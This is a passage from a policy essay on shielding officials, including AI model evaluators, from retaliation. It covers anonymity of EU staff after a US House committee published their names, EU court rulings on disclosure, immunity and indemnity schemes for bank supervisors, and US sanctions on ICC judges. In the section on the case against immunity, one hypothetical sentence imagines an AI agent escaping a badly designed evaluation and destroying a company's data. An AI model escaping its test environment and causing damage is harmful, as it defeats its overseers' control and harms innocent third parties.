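Three days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Article 24 of the EU's Staff Regulations obliges the Commission to protect its staff and that this could include legal and financial help (Bonini, 2026, *New EU-US tensions over European digital rules*). In May the Commission said it was considering a complaint to a national data protection authority on behalf of the staff, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission considers possible complaint regarding disclosure of its staff’s personal data*. The complaint would target the companies that had handed over unredacted emails, not the committee. By 22 May the Commission had not decided whether to file it.

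European law protects officials' names much more strongly against a European parliament than against the US Congress. eucrim's *Balancing Privacy and Scrutiny* describes a case (C-33/22) in which an Austrian parliamentary inquiry published a witness's full name although he had asked to remain anonymous. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2024 that data protection law applies to such inquiries, so an Austrian regulator could hear his complaint. A European regulator has no practical power over a committee of the US Congress, and even a successful complaint against the companies would not make the names secret again.

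The publication also affected national regulators. In May 2026 the Dutch press reported that American companies had passed on the names of staff at the Netherlands' competition and privacy authorities. DutchNews' *US tech firms share Dutch regulator officials’ names with senate* (2026) listed Microsoft and Meta among the companies. A government memo in June, *TK-brief over delen persoonsgegevens van ambtenaren in het publieke domein* (2026), traced the competition authority's names to the House committee's report and found no sign so far that Meta had passed on personal data. The interior ministry told parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that both regulators had responded by using general mailboxes as far as possible and leaving staff names out of letters. The ministry admitted that it could not rule out further exposure.

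Some officials have gone further than using general mailboxes. According to press reports, the head of the Commission's Digital Services Act enforcement team said colleagues were switching to an encrypted app and setting messages to delete themselves. In March the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, cited these reports in a letter to ten companies, including OpenAI. He reminded them that his subpoenas also covered future messages from European officials and told them to preserve the self-deleting messages too (House Judiciary Committee, 2026, *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech*). The AI Office also regulates OpenAI, so a similar demand could expose the people who supervise AI models.

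Deleting messages is a bad substitute for anonymity. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, the Commission could not produce a text message that the French president had sent its president about a trade agreement, because the app's disappearing-messages feature was on. Officials who delete their records make misconduct harder to prove, and they also lose evidence that could clear them of a false accusation.

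The American objection is that people who use public power owe the public their names. *US to EU*, a commentary in the trade publication Bioplastics News, relays the complaint that Commission officials want anonymity for themselves while pursuing policies that would end it for internet users. Its better argument is that anonymity hides conflicts of interest. Suppose an official drafts a law that will hurt American technology companies, and he or his wife has bet on their shares falling. No outsider can discover this if his name appears nowhere, or check whether he used to work for a competitor or copied his text from a lobbyist.

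That concern is legitimate, but it does not justify what the committee did. Exposing a conflict of interest requires information about an official's investments and past jobs, which a list of email addresses does not contain. Protecting private individuals could explain why the committee removed company employees' names, but then the committee should also have removed the names of civil society staff. The Commission's approach also has a weakness, because a rule based on seniority protects junior officials whether or not they have a conflict of interest.

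### Two EU judgments on names

In *Bavarian Lager* (C-28/08 P, 2010), the EU Court of Justice allowed the European Commission to withhold the names of five people who had attended a 1996 meeting between the Commission, British officials and a brewers' association. The meeting concerned British rules on which beers pubs could sell. An importer of German beer, which had complained to the Commission about those rules, asked who had attended. The Commission released the minutes but blacked out the five names because two of the people had refused consent and it could not reach the other three. The court held that a name is personal data even when it appears in a record of someone's work, and that the importer had not shown why it needed these names.

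In *ClientEarth v EFSA* (C-615/13 P, 2015), the EU Court of Justice instead ruled for disclosure. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had asked outside scientists to comment on draft guidance about pesticides. It published their names and comments but would not reveal who had made which comment. Two campaign groups, ClientEarth and PAN Europe, wanted to check whether experts with industry ties had influenced the guidance. They cited a study which found that most members of one EFSA working group had links to industry lobbies.

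The Court of Justice agreed with EFSA that the link between an expert and a comment is personal data. But the groups had given a specific reason for needing this information, so the court asked whether disclosure would harm the experts. EFSA had claimed only in general terms that disclosure might damage their privacy and integrity. The court rejected that claim because any authority could make it about any expert, and added that disclosure might even help the experts dispel suspicions of bias.

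The two rulings are consistent. A person who asks for a name must first show a specific need for it, and the institution must then weigh any real danger to the person named. The beer importer did not establish a need, while EFSA could not show that disclosure would put anyone in danger. An AI oversight body that wants to keep names secret should therefore record actual threats as they occur. It can also cite the February publication and the American visa bans, since EFSA had no comparable evidence. It should still expect to lose some cases, because neither event shows that every junior official is at risk.

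### A layered rule

The best compromise is to withhold names from the public but give them to someone independent who can check for bias. For each report that an AI oversight body issues in its own name, an ethics officer would keep a sealed register of who did the work, along with each person's investments, past employers and close family ties to the industry. A court could open the register if the developer or a member of the public gave a specific reason to suspect bias.

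The developer could still object to particular people. Before testing starts, it would give the ethics officer the names of anyone it considers biased, such as a former employee who is suing it, with a reason for each. The officer would check the names against the register and remove anyone with a real conflict from the case, without telling the developer whether any names matched. If reasons were not required, a developer could list every qualified evaluator it knows of and watch for a slowdown in the work, which would suggest a match.

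The published report would disclose evaluators' conflicts of interest but not their names. For example, readers might learn that one of five evaluators had worked for a competitor until 2024 and had taken no part in scoring the results. They could then judge whether the precautions were adequate. They would have to trust the ethics officer to list every conflict, so an outside auditor should check a sample of reports against the register each year.

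The developer should know the name of anyone who imposes a fine or orders a model off the market. These decisions involve more discretion than a test result does, and the developer needs a chance to object before they are made. This leaves a few people exposed to retaliation, so they need the strongest protection in other forms.

If the minister can dismiss the ethics officer or demand a copy of the register, the government could use it as a list of people to punish. The officer should therefore have secure tenure, and the system should log every time anyone opens an entry. The names should stay sealed after officials leave their posts, since retaliation can come later, as it did for Thierry Breton.

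### How anonymity fails

Leaks are the most obvious danger, and the oversight body cannot prevent all of them. The House committee could get the emails from the companies without breaking into the Commission's systems. A general mailbox keeps names out of future correspondence, but the developer's staff will still take notes at meetings. Hackers could also expose names. In November 2026, the Commission found that attackers had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, its online training platform, according to *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026). A register that links names to sensitive findings would be a far more attractive target and should not be on a network connected to the internet.

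Outsiders can also work out a name from public information. The EU publishes an official staff directory, according to the Publications Office of the European Union's *Protection of your personal data*, so a job title left in a document may be enough to identify someone. People in small teams are easier to identify. Suppose a report comes from a unit of 36 people and reveals two unrelated facts about its author, each true of one in four people there. The first fact leaves nine candidates and the second leaves about two. Even a conflict-of-interest disclosure can therefore identify someone, so small bodies can protect officials better by publishing these disclosures once a year for all their reports together.

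Expertise is the hardest identifying detail to disguise. If only one person in a unit has worked on engineered viruses, every developer will know who wrote the chapter on them. Her earlier papers may also identify her if they use the same methods or phrases. The body could remove the technical detail that identifies her, but then other scientists could not properly check her work. It could write the chapter jointly with a partner institute so that there are more possible authors, but this works only if the partner's specialists actually contribute. If neither is possible, the body should tell her before she accepts the assignment that it cannot keep her name secret.

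## Immunity from suit, legal defence and indemnification

An official whose name leaks may soon be sued. Full legal protection bars suits over acts done in good faith, makes the state the defendant in her place, pays legal costs as they arise and covers any damages. It continues after she leaves office, but she loses it if she acted in bad faith.

### Barring suits over good-faith acts

Banking has the most developed standards, because people who lose money in a bank failure often look for someone to sue. Shareholders may sue a supervisor for closing a bank, and depositors may sue for leaving it open too long. *Do not attack the watchdog!*, an article on supervisors' liability in Europe, observed that claims against supervisors seemed to follow most bank failures. AI evaluators could also face suits from both sides. A developer might sue over a report that delayed a launch, and victims of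 a cyberattack might sue over a report that cleared the model used in it. The victims would not be retaliating, but fear of their lawsuits could still make an evaluator's report too cautious.

The main international standard is Principle 2 of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). It requires laws that protect the supervisor and its staff against lawsuits over anything they do or fail to do while carrying out their duties in good faith. New Zealand's central bank law has such a rule, and *To Protect or Not to Protect, That is the Question* (Delston and Campbell, 2006) uses it as a common-law model. The paper argues that the protection must be in a statute because it limits other people's rights, and they need to know exactly where the limits are.

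An official still bears the cost of proving that the bar on suits applies, and a claimant who alleges bad faith may overcome it. Delston and Campbell raised the possibility that this cost alone could have a chilling effect on supervisors.

The wording of a liability rule can also undermine other protections, such as secret voting. In South Korea, members of the central bank's policy committee who attend a meeting are jointly liable to the bank for damage the committee causes deliberately or through negligence. Khan notes that members who clearly express their dissent at the meeting are not liable. A member who fears a claim therefore has a reason to put her dissent on record, which makes votes harder to keep secret.

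### Making the state the defendant

The United States usually removes its employees from such cases. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, when someone sues a federal employee for negligence or a similar wrong, the Attorney General can certify that she was acting within the scope of her job. The United States then replaces her as the defendant, so her own assets are no longer at stake, and the case moves to federal court if it began in state court. If the Attorney General refuses to certify, the employee can ask the court to do so.

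Substituting the government for the employee as defendant can also end the case. The United States has not agreed to be sued for libel, so if a developer sued a federal tester for libel over a report, the court would normally substitute the government and then dismiss the claim. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that substitution can leave a claimant with no remedy.

The Act does not cover claims that an employee violated the Constitution, or claims under federal statutes that allow suits against individuals. A developer could try to turn a complaint about a critical report into a constitutional claim, for example by alleging that the tester had punished the company for criticising the government. The Supreme Court refused to allow damages for that kind of claim in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), but the tester would still need a lawyer to get the case dismissed.

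The Bahamas reaches a similar result more simply. According to Khan, its law bars suits against the central bank's directors and makes the bank liable instead.

### Paying lawyers as the bills arrive

Principle 2 also requires countries to protect supervisors adequately against the cost of defending themselves, but it does not specify when the money must be paid. The timing mattered in Kosovo, where the law obliged the central bank to cover the legal costs of staff unless they had committed intentional wrongdoing or gross neglect. Khan, citing a 2013 IMF assessment, reports that employees nevertheless had to pay everything themselves until a court definitively cleared them. Even then, the bank could dispute the bills and withhold payment until a court ordered it to pay.

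Suppose a developer sues an evaluator, and her defence costs €5,000 a month for 30 months, or €150,000 in total. She can raise €75,000 from savings and loans. She would win if the case reached judgment. The developer offers to drop the suit at any time if she withdraws her finding. All these figures are invented:

| | Employer pays as bills arrive | Employer reimburses her once a court clears her |
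|---|---|---|
| Fees she has paid by month 15 | €0 | €75,000 |
| What happens next | She defends the case and wins | Her money runs out and she settles |
| Fees she gets back | None to recover | €0, because no court cleared her |
| Value of the time she loses | €10,000 | €5,000 |
| Her total loss | €10,000 | €80,000 |

Both employers promise to cover the same €150,000, but the promise of reimbursement leaves this evaluator no better off than no promise, because she never reaches the judgment that would trigger it. If the developer can guess how much money she has, it can bring a weak case and wait for her to run out.

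An evaluator who could raise the full €150,000 would do better, but she would still lose money. If she borrowed it gradually at 8 percent, she would owe about €15,000 in interest by the end, and many schemes would not refund it.

The official weighing five threats already had for-cause protection, but it was indemnification that led her to write an honest report instead of a softened one. Indemnification can have that effect on someone with limited savings only if it pays in advance. With reimbursement, her expected loss would stay at €21,500, above her limit of €20,000.

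Deposit insurers, the bodies that repay customers when a bank fails, have a more precise standard than the Basel one. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' *Guidance for the Establishment of a Legal Protection Scheme* (2010) recommends providing a defence against civil, administrative and criminal claims automatically, without further conditions. The defence should cover reasonable fees for lawyers and expert witnesses, and any bonds or guarantees a court demands. If the proceedings show that the person defended broke the law or acted in bad faith, she must repay the money.

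Philippine law allows the central bank to pay an employee's legal defence costs in advance if she promises to repay the money if she is found not to be entitled to it. But the central bank's own board decides whether she must repay, so an employee who has fallen out with the board might hesitate to accept the money. It would be safer for a court to make that decision.

### Damages and claims after leaving office

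A bar on suits over good-faith acts should make damages awards rare, but a court may wrongly find bad faith or refuse to apply the bar. Principle 2 does not mention paying damages, and countries differ widely on it. In New Zealand the government, not the central bank, indemnifies central bank staff. The minister must then tell parliament who was paid, how much and why, which makes abuse of the indemnity easier to spot.

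In the United States, the Justice Department may pay a judgment against one of its employees if she was acting within the scope of her job and the Attorney General, or a designee, finds that payment is in the interest of the United States. The department normally decides only after the verdict, and only if it has money available. This discretion seems to favour employees in ordinary times. James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Joanna Schwartz examined 171 successful constitutional claims involving federal prison staff for *The Myth of Personal Liability* (2020), and found that employees or their insurers contributed in only about 5 percent. Still, an employee has to decide what to put in a report years before she can learn whether the government will pay.

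Claims are often brought after the official has left. Under a footnote to Principle 2, protection continues after an appointment or job ends, and it covers outside professionals who carry out tasks for the supervisor. This would be very important for AI bodies, which rely on contractors and short-term specialists. Of the 143 central bank laws that Khan reviewed, only six explicitly protect former board members or staff. The Dominican Republic pays for the defence of people who have left, including staff dismissed for refusing to lend unlawfully to public or private bodies, provided that they challenged the order to lend before the competent authorities.

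### What a bad-faith exception can cost

Nearly every scheme withdraws protection from officials who acted in bad faith, since few people would defend paying the legal bills of someone who took a bribe. But claimants can allege bad faith far more easily than they can prove it, as *Three Rivers v Bank of England* showed.

In July 1991 regulators shut down the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had hidden enormous losses through fraud. The Bank of England had licensed BCCI in Britain, and in 1993 more than 6,000 depositors, including Three Rivers, a local council, sued the Bank of England. British law protected the Bank of England and its staff from claims of negligence but not of bad faith. Proctor's *The liability of financial regulators for bank failures* explains that this left open a claim for misfeasance in public office, which applies to officials who use their powers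 for an improper purpose.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the depositors had to prove a form of dishonesty, namely that the officials knew, or did not care, that they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause losses. In 2001 the judges voted three to two to let the case go to trial. The trial began in January 2004, and the opening speeches took about 200 days in court. BCCI's liquidators, who were running the case, abandoned it in November 2005 and later paid the Bank about £73 million towards its legal costs.

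The Bank's staff had important protection because the Bank was the only defendant and paid for the defence. But the claimants had accused more than twenty officials of dishonesty, and those still alive spent years waiting to clear their names. The immunity from negligence claims may have made this worse. An official inquiry in 1992 had criticised the Bank's supervision of BCCI, so the depositors had a real grievance, but they could not pursue it in court without accusing individual supervisors of dishonesty.

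Courts can reduce this problem by requiring a claimant to produce, early in the case, specific evidence that a named person acted in bad faith. That would stop many weak claims, but also some good ones, since the evidence is often in the regulator's own files. A judge could inspect those files privately before deciding whether the case should proceed.

### How far countries meet the standards

Legal protection for supervisors is common but often incomplete. *Good Supervision Revisited* (2023), an IMF working paper, reviewed 60 assessments of banking supervision between 2012 and mid-2023. Compliance was weakest on Basel Principle 2, mainly because supervisors lacked independence and resources. Nearly a fifth of the jurisdictions either lacked legal protection for supervisory staff or had significant deficiencies in it.

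Of the 143 central bank laws in Khan's 2018 survey, only 76 mention liability, and 43 of those exclude it at least partly. Just 18 explicitly provide for indemnification. Another 33 of the 76 do not define the standard of conduct an official must meet to keep her protection. Khan looked only at central bank laws, and some of these countries may protect officials through other statutes.

According to IADI, 71 percent of the deposit insurance systems that replied to a 2007 survey had some form of legal protection. Among those that described who was covered, 82 percent protected all or nearly all staff and 11 percent protected only senior officers. A scheme limited to senior officers would leave out most of the people who inspect banks or test AI models.

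Central bank governors often have less protection than these figures suggest. In Central Banking's *Governors still lack immunity* (2026), 44 of 64 central banks said their governors had no immunity from prosecution, and eight said they had partial immunity. The share with none fell to 68.8 percent from 74.6 percent a year earlier, perhaps partly because the survey had added "partial immunity" as an answer. These results are compatible with the IMF's more favourable one because a country can meet the Basel standard by barring civil suits and paying for lawyers while giving its governor no immunity from criminal charges.

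### Whether protection changes what supervisors do

Very few studies have tested whether legal protection changes supervisors' conduct. *Liability of financial regulators* sets out the two main predictions. The threat of a lawsuit might frighten regulators into doing too little, or it might make them more careful.

In a 2013 survey of senior financial supervisors across the EU, 105 answered in full, and most considered the effect of liability neutral or positive. Those who believed that the law limited their organisation's liability gave much the same answers as those who did not, which is some evidence against the idea that liability makes supervisors timid.

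However, the survey was about suits against the organisation. Supervisors have far less to fear from a suit against their employer than from one in which they could lose their own house. Senior officials may also be reluctant to admit that fear affects their work. The survey therefore gives some support for keeping institutions liable but is weak evidence about personal liability.

*Good Supervision Revisited* reports that banks tended to be less fragile in countries that came closer to meeting the first two Basel principles. Those principles cover budgets, powers and independence as well as legal protection, so legal protection may have contributed little to the result. A better test would compare how quickly supervisors acted against weak banks before and after a country introduced personal immunity, using similar countries without the reform as a control.

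### When prosecutors attacked the Bank of Italy

Immunity from civil suits does not protect against criminal prosecution. Paolo Baffi became governor of the Bank of Italy in 1975. With Mario Sarcinelli, who was in charge of supervision, he carried out more than 600 inspections in a few years, many at institutions that nobody had inspected for a very long time. In August 1977 their inspectors entered Italcasse, a bank for savings banks that also channelled money to the ruling Christian Democrats, and stayed for more than seven months. They found irregularities so serious that commissioners took over the bank (Boatti, 2026, *1979. Assalto alla Banca di Italia*).

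On 24 March 1979 Rome's judicial authorities took action against Baffi and Sarcinelli, who were accused of failing to pass information to the courts about an inspection report on Credito Industriale Sardo. Assolombarda's *Attacco alla Banca d'Italia* (2026) links this Sardinian lender to the industrialist Nino Rovelli. The Bank normally forwarded reports that revealed a possible crime, and according to Boatti this one revealed none. Sarcinelli went to prison. L'Unità (1989) reported that Baffi was spared prison because of his age and health.

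Sarcinelli lost his responsibility for supervision, and Baffi resigned that autumn. A judge cleared both men on 11 June 1981, more than two years after the charges (Mancino, 2026, in *L'attacco alla Banca d'Italia che cambiò il Paese*), but other people were running the Bank by then.

Boatti and Beniamino Andrea Piccone, the historian whose book he was reviewing, see the prosecution as a deliberate attack by politicians and financiers whose interests the inspections threatened. Both are strongly sympathetic to Baffi, and an acquittal alone does not prove a prosecutor's motive, but other evidence supports their view. The magistrates summoned economists who had signed a statement supporting Baffi, and one magistrate berated them. In 1984 Cesare D'Anna, a senior prosecutor at Italy's highest court, used his retirement speech to ask the two accused men to forgive what he called a distorted and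 unjust use of judicial power.

A modern indemnity would have paid for their lawyers, but most of the damage was done within days of the charges, when Sarcinelli could no longer supervise banks. To prevent that, the law would have had to require that someone independent of the Rome prosecutors approve any charges over official acts, or at least any suspension before trial. It would also have needed a rule on who took over open inspections, so that removing one official did not stop them.

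### Valeria Gontareva after Ukraine's banking clean-up

Valeria Gontareva ran the National Bank of Ukraine from 2014 to 2017 and closed about half of Ukraine's 180 or so banks. In December 2016 the state nationalised PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, after finding a hole of more than $5 billion in its accounts. Its main owners had been the businessmen Ihor Kolomoisky and Gennadiy Bogolyubov.

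The worst attacks came after Gontareva had left office and moved to London. In August 2019 a car hit her there and broke bones in her foot. In September someone burned her daughter-in-law's car in Kyiv, police searched Gontareva's flat there, and a fire destroyed her house outside the city. Ukrainian investigators had also summoned her for questioning over her time at the central bank. She blamed Kolomoisky, who denied any involvement. Nobody has proved who ordered the attacks, and the collision in London may have been an accident.

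Her case involved both legal and physical threats, which need different remedies. A legal defence fund could pay for a response to the summons, while the fires called for police protection, secure housing and insurance against loss. Many schemes cover only legal costs. EU staff have somewhat broader protection because Article 24 of their Staff Regulations also requires the EU to assist them when their property is attacked. The EU must also compensate them for the damage if they cannot obtain compensation from the attacker and did not provoke the damage deliberately or through serious negligence.

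Ukraine later reduced what former bank owners could gain from attacking the officials involved. A law of May 2020 stopped courts from returning a nationalised or liquidated bank to its former owners, although courts could still award them money. In July 2025 the High Court in London found that Kolomoisky and Bogolyubov had defrauded PrivatBank. The ruling supported the central bank's view of PrivatBank, but came almost six years after Gontareva's house burned down.

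### The EU's immunity and a governor accused of bribery

EU officials have an immunity that also covers criminal proceedings. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, no member state may bring legal proceedings against them for what they do, say or write in their official capacity, even after they leave. The immunity exists for the EU's benefit rather than theirs, so their institution must waive it whenever doing so would not harm the EU's interests. An official can challenge the waiver in the EU's courts. People who suffer damage can still claim compensation from the EU.

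Latvia prosecuted Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the central bank governor whose suspension the Court of Justice annulled in 2019, for bribery. The Latvian court asked the Court of Justice whether this immunity protected him, because he also sat on the ECB's Governing Council. In November 2021 the Court of Justice ruled (C-3/20) that a national governor has immunity for acts he performs as a member of an ECB body, even after he leaves office. But it held that fraud, corruption and money laundering are not official acts.

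The court also ruled that national prosecutors can proceed without asking the ECB if the alleged conduct was obviously not official. If the conduct was official, or they have doubts, they must consult the ECB, which decides whether to waive immunity for official acts. In the meantime, prosecutors can investigate, gather evidence and serve an indictment.

This arrangement has a large advantage over the Italian one of 1979, because an institution separate from the prosecuting state decides whether to lift an official's immunity. But a prosecutor who wants to harass a governor can still describe an official decision as corruption and start investigating, and the governor may need a court to stop him. The immunity also applies only within the EU's member states, so an American or Chinese court need not recognise it.

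### When the government controls the money

Most schemes assume the government supports the official. The Attorney General decides whether a federal employee acted within the scope of her job and whether paying a judgment against her serves the country. The Justice Department also decides whether to provide her with a lawyer, and generally does not if federal prosecutors have charged her. An administration that wants to punish her can refuse her all these protections without accusing her of anything.

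Those decisions can change with the government. When the writer E. Jean Carroll sued Donald Trump for libel over remarks he made as president, the Justice Department certified in 2020 that he was acting within the scope of his job. It abandoned that position in 2023 under President Biden, then tried again in 2025, after Trump returned to office, to replace him as defendant with the United States. A federal appeals court refused. Reasonable lawyers disagreed about whether the remarks were part of his job, but an evaluator whose case lasted five years could see her protection change in the same way.

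An uncertain indemnity still has some value. Suppose the official in the earlier example has for-cause protection and an indemnity that cuts her loss from a lawsuit from €80,000 to €10,000 if the government honours it. If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of refusal, her average loss from a lawsuit is €45,000, her expected loss from all five threats is €18,000, and she signs the honest report. If she thinks the chance is 80 percent, the total rises to €20,100 and she softens the report. One well-publicised refusal could therefore lead many officials to soften their reports, even if they have never needed a lawyer themselves.

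A legal right to have defence costs paid is better than leaving payment to the employer's discretion. The statute could require the employer to pay reasonable legal bills within, say, 30 days unless a court finds strong evidence of bad faith. An independent lawyer could check the bills so that the employer would not see the details of the defence. But a court order takes time to enforce, and a hostile legislature could cut the budget that funds the payments.

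### Insurance and independent funds

Money from outside the government's control can fill the gap. The main choices fail in different circumstances:

| Source of payment | Who can refuse | When it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity | A minister or department | The government is the retaliator |
| Commercial insurance | The insurer, under the contract | The official faces criminal charges, or claims rise after a threat |
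| Independent fund | Its trustees | Several large cases arrive together |

Insurance gives an official a contract that a minister cannot cancel. The US government already reimburses many managers and law enforcement officers for up to half the cost of their own liability policies. But policies usually cap payouts and exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Many cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so someone who leaves public service needs extra cover for later claims. An insurer may also prefer a cheap settlement to a long defence. If the settlement requires an evaluator to withdraw a true finding, the developer gets what it wanted, so she should have the right to reject it without losing her cover.

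An independent fund can promise to defend findings on principle. The oversight body would pay into it each year, before any dispute, and trustees whom the minister cannot dismiss would decide claims under published rules. Suppose a team of 40 faces one lawsuit every five years, each costing €150,000. The average cost is €30,000 a year, or €750 per person. But a developer that sued three people at once would cost the fund €450,000, equal to 15 years of contributions at that rate. The fund would need a reserve from the start, or its own insurance against a year of unusually high claims.

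A government indemnity is the cheapest way to handle ordinary claims, and a state can pay far larger damages than any small fund. The best arrangement is probably to use the indemnity first and have a fund step in automatically if the government has not paid within a fixed period. The fund could then sue the government to recover the money while the official's lawyers kept working. If the government is likely to seize the fund's assets, the fund could hold some of them in another country.

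### The case against immunity

Immunity removes one reason to be careful. An evaluator who knows that nobody can sue her may skip a tedious test or ignore a colleague's warning. Immunity can also leave innocent people to bear the losses from her mistake. If an AI agent escapes from a badly designed evaluation and destroys a small company's data, the company may be unable to recover damages from testers who acted in good faith.

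Courts have taken the second objection seriously. Delston and Campbell explain that the European Court of Human Rights allows countries to limit lawsuits but has warned against giving immunity to large groups of people or blocking whole categories of claims. They accept immunity for individual supervisors but argue that states must leave some way to obtain compensation.

The usual reply is to protect the individual and keep the institution liable. Spain, for example, lets people who suffer damage sue the supervisory authority. The company with the destroyed data could then recover its losses from the testing body without proving that any evaluator was dishonest. In *Three Rivers*, allowing a claim against the Bank for ordinary negligence might have spared its staff years of accusations. Keeping the institution liable departs from the Basel standard, however, which calls for protecting the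 supervisory authority as well as its staff.

Supervisors have reason to want that wider protection, because a small testing body could lose its whole budget in one lawsuit, and its managers might then press staff to avoid any finding that could lead to one. The state could prevent this by paying damages from general funds, perhaps with a cap on claims for lost profits, since a delayed launch could cost a developer hundreds of millions. People with physical injuries or destroyed property would have a stronger claim to full compensation.

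Making an institution liable does not by itself make individuals careful, so the employer needs to investigate mistakes and discipline people who were seriously negligent. Some governments can also recover damages from the official. That discourages recklessness, but it gives a hostile government another way to punish her. A court should therefore decide whether she must pay, and the law should limit the amount to a fixed share of her salary unless she acted in bad faith.

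## Preparing for sanctions by a foreign state

None of the protections described so far binds a foreign state. The United States is especially well placed to punish officials abroad because so many payments and online services pass through American companies. The best evidence of the effects comes from the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Between February 2025 and August 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on thirteen of the court's judges, prosecutors and lawyers. In October 2026, it announced sanctions on the whole court.

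### How a designation reaches someone abroad

The process begins with an executive order in which the president declares a national emergency and describes the conduct he wants to stop. The Secretary of State can then name individuals, and the Treasury adds them to a public list, with no requirement to hear their side first.

Kai Ambos, a law professor at Göttingen, describes the direct effects in Verfassungsblog's *The Sanctioning of Law* (2025). The order freezes all of the sanctioned person's assets that are in the United States or held by Americans. Americans may not supply her with money, goods or services, or accept them from her, without a Treasury licence. She and her family cannot enter the country.

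An asset freeze does little harm to someone with no American assets. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned by the United States in August 2025, told journalists that the ban on services was "at the heart of the sanctions". According to Agence Europe's *Sanctioned by US, ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns*, the ban hurts in Europe because international systems such as Visa and Mastercard handled two-thirds of card transactions in the euro area in the first half of 2024.

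Foreign firms then spread the damage by over-complying. American law does not normally forbid a European bank to move euros between two European customers. But the US government can sanction foreigners who give a listed person material support, and a payment that involves the United States can lead to large fines. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for handling dollar payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

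Suppose a bank earns €300 a year from a judge's account and would lose €1 billion if the United States punished it for serving her (both figures are invented). The bank would expect to lose money by keeping the account if it thought the yearly chance of punishment was above about one in three million. No compliance department can rule out a risk that small, so a bank may drop her even if its lawyers think serving her is legal.

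### How the sanctions on the court grew

In September 2020, during his first presidency, Donald Trump's administration designated Fatou Bensouda, then the ICC's chief prosecutor, and one of her senior colleagues. The court had authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that covered alleged crimes by American forces. President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office and signed a new one, Executive Order 14203, on 6 February 2025. The designations under it came in stages:

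| Date | Who | Connection with the disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor | Sought arrest warrants for Israeli leaders over Gaza |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Solomy Balungi Bossa and Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza | Authorised the Afghanistan investigation in 2020 |
| 5 June 2025 | Judges Reine Alapini-Gansou and Beti Hohler | Approved the warrants for Israeli leaders |
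| 20 August 2025 | Judges Kimberly Prost and Nicolas Guillou | Prost authorised the Afghanistan investigation; Guillou approved the warrants |
| 20 August 2025 | Deputy prosecutors Nazhat Shameem Khan and Mame Mandiaye Niang | Took over the Gaza investigation |
| 18 December 2025 | Judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin | Voted on 15 December to reject an appeal by Israel |
| 18 August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer | Akane had presided over the December appeal |

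The choice of which judges to sanction closely tracked how they had ruled. Ambos notes that in the Afghanistan case, the United States designated judges who had authorised the investigation but not Rosario Aitala, who had helped to refuse authorisation a year earlier. It also did not designate two judges who had voted for the investigation but had since retired. It designated Lordkipanidze and Damdin three days after they voted on an appeal, and Akane eight months after the same appeal. Any colleague could see what kind of ruling would bring sanctions, but not when they would come.

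On 9 October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a ban on transactions with the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself (AFP's *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026)). "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said. The ban exempts some services and takes effect on 7 April 2027, giving firms six months to wind down their dealings. It could cut the court off from banks, insurers and software companies, which would affect hundreds of employees who have never worked on a case involving an American or an Israeli.

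### What designated judges lose

Beti Hohler, a Slovenian, described the effects of US sanctions to members of the European Parliament in the spring of 2026. Her credit cards stopped working immediately, and she lost her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight. The next day, a European bank that had served her for decades said it was closing her account. Banks have also rejected euro payments between her and other people in Europe. Justice Info's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty* takes its title from her testimony. She said a card that works today may fail tomorrow, and an insurer may cancel her home insurance.

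Kimberly Prost, a Canadian who had worked on sanctions for the UN Security Council before becoming a judge, told the Associated Press (2025) that an e-book she had bought vanished from her device. She called such problems small annoyances that accumulate. Karim Khan's banks closed his accounts, and the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his court email address. Microsoft has denied that it ever stopped serving the court.

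Sanctions also harm officials' families. Ibáñez Carranza's daughters can no longer attend conferences in the United States, and Hohler said relatives of designated officials had lost visas, jobs and places to study. Harm to their children may deter officials who would accept losses of their own.

The judges were asking governments for help when they gave these accounts, so they had reason to emphasize the worst effects. But their accounts agree, and there is some confirmation from a bank. In July 2025 the United States also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, and the manager of her Italian bank publicly expressed regret at having to close her account.

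How much a designation harms someone also depends on their nationality. Ambos told Justice Info that France and Canada can protect their judges to some extent, while weaker countries may not be able to. Even French support has limits. Guillou was still under sanctions months after President Macron reportedly wrote to Trump asking him to lift them.

### Washington's case against the court

The United States objects that neither it nor Israel has joined the ICC, so the court has no right to try their citizens. Marc Weller, an international lawyer, takes this objection seriously in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). International tribunals traditionally judge only states that have consented, and a country that sends troops all over the world is unusually exposed to a court that claims jurisdiction wherever they serve. The ICC claims jurisdiction because the alleged crimes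 took place on the territory of its members, which include Afghanistan and, since 2015, Palestine.

Weller replies that states can already prosecute foreigners for atrocities and should be able to hand that power to a shared court. He is less persuaded by the court's own argument that it acts in the common interest of all states, which he calls "somewhat daring". Both sides of the dispute have respectable legal arguments.

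But a state can dispute jurisdiction without cutting off a judge's credit cards or barring her daughters from conferences. The designations of individuals look like personal retaliation under the working test in the first section, because they single out people, closely follow particular votes and come without a hearing. The October measure targets the institution instead, although its effects on staff could be just as severe.

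### Whether the court changed its decisions

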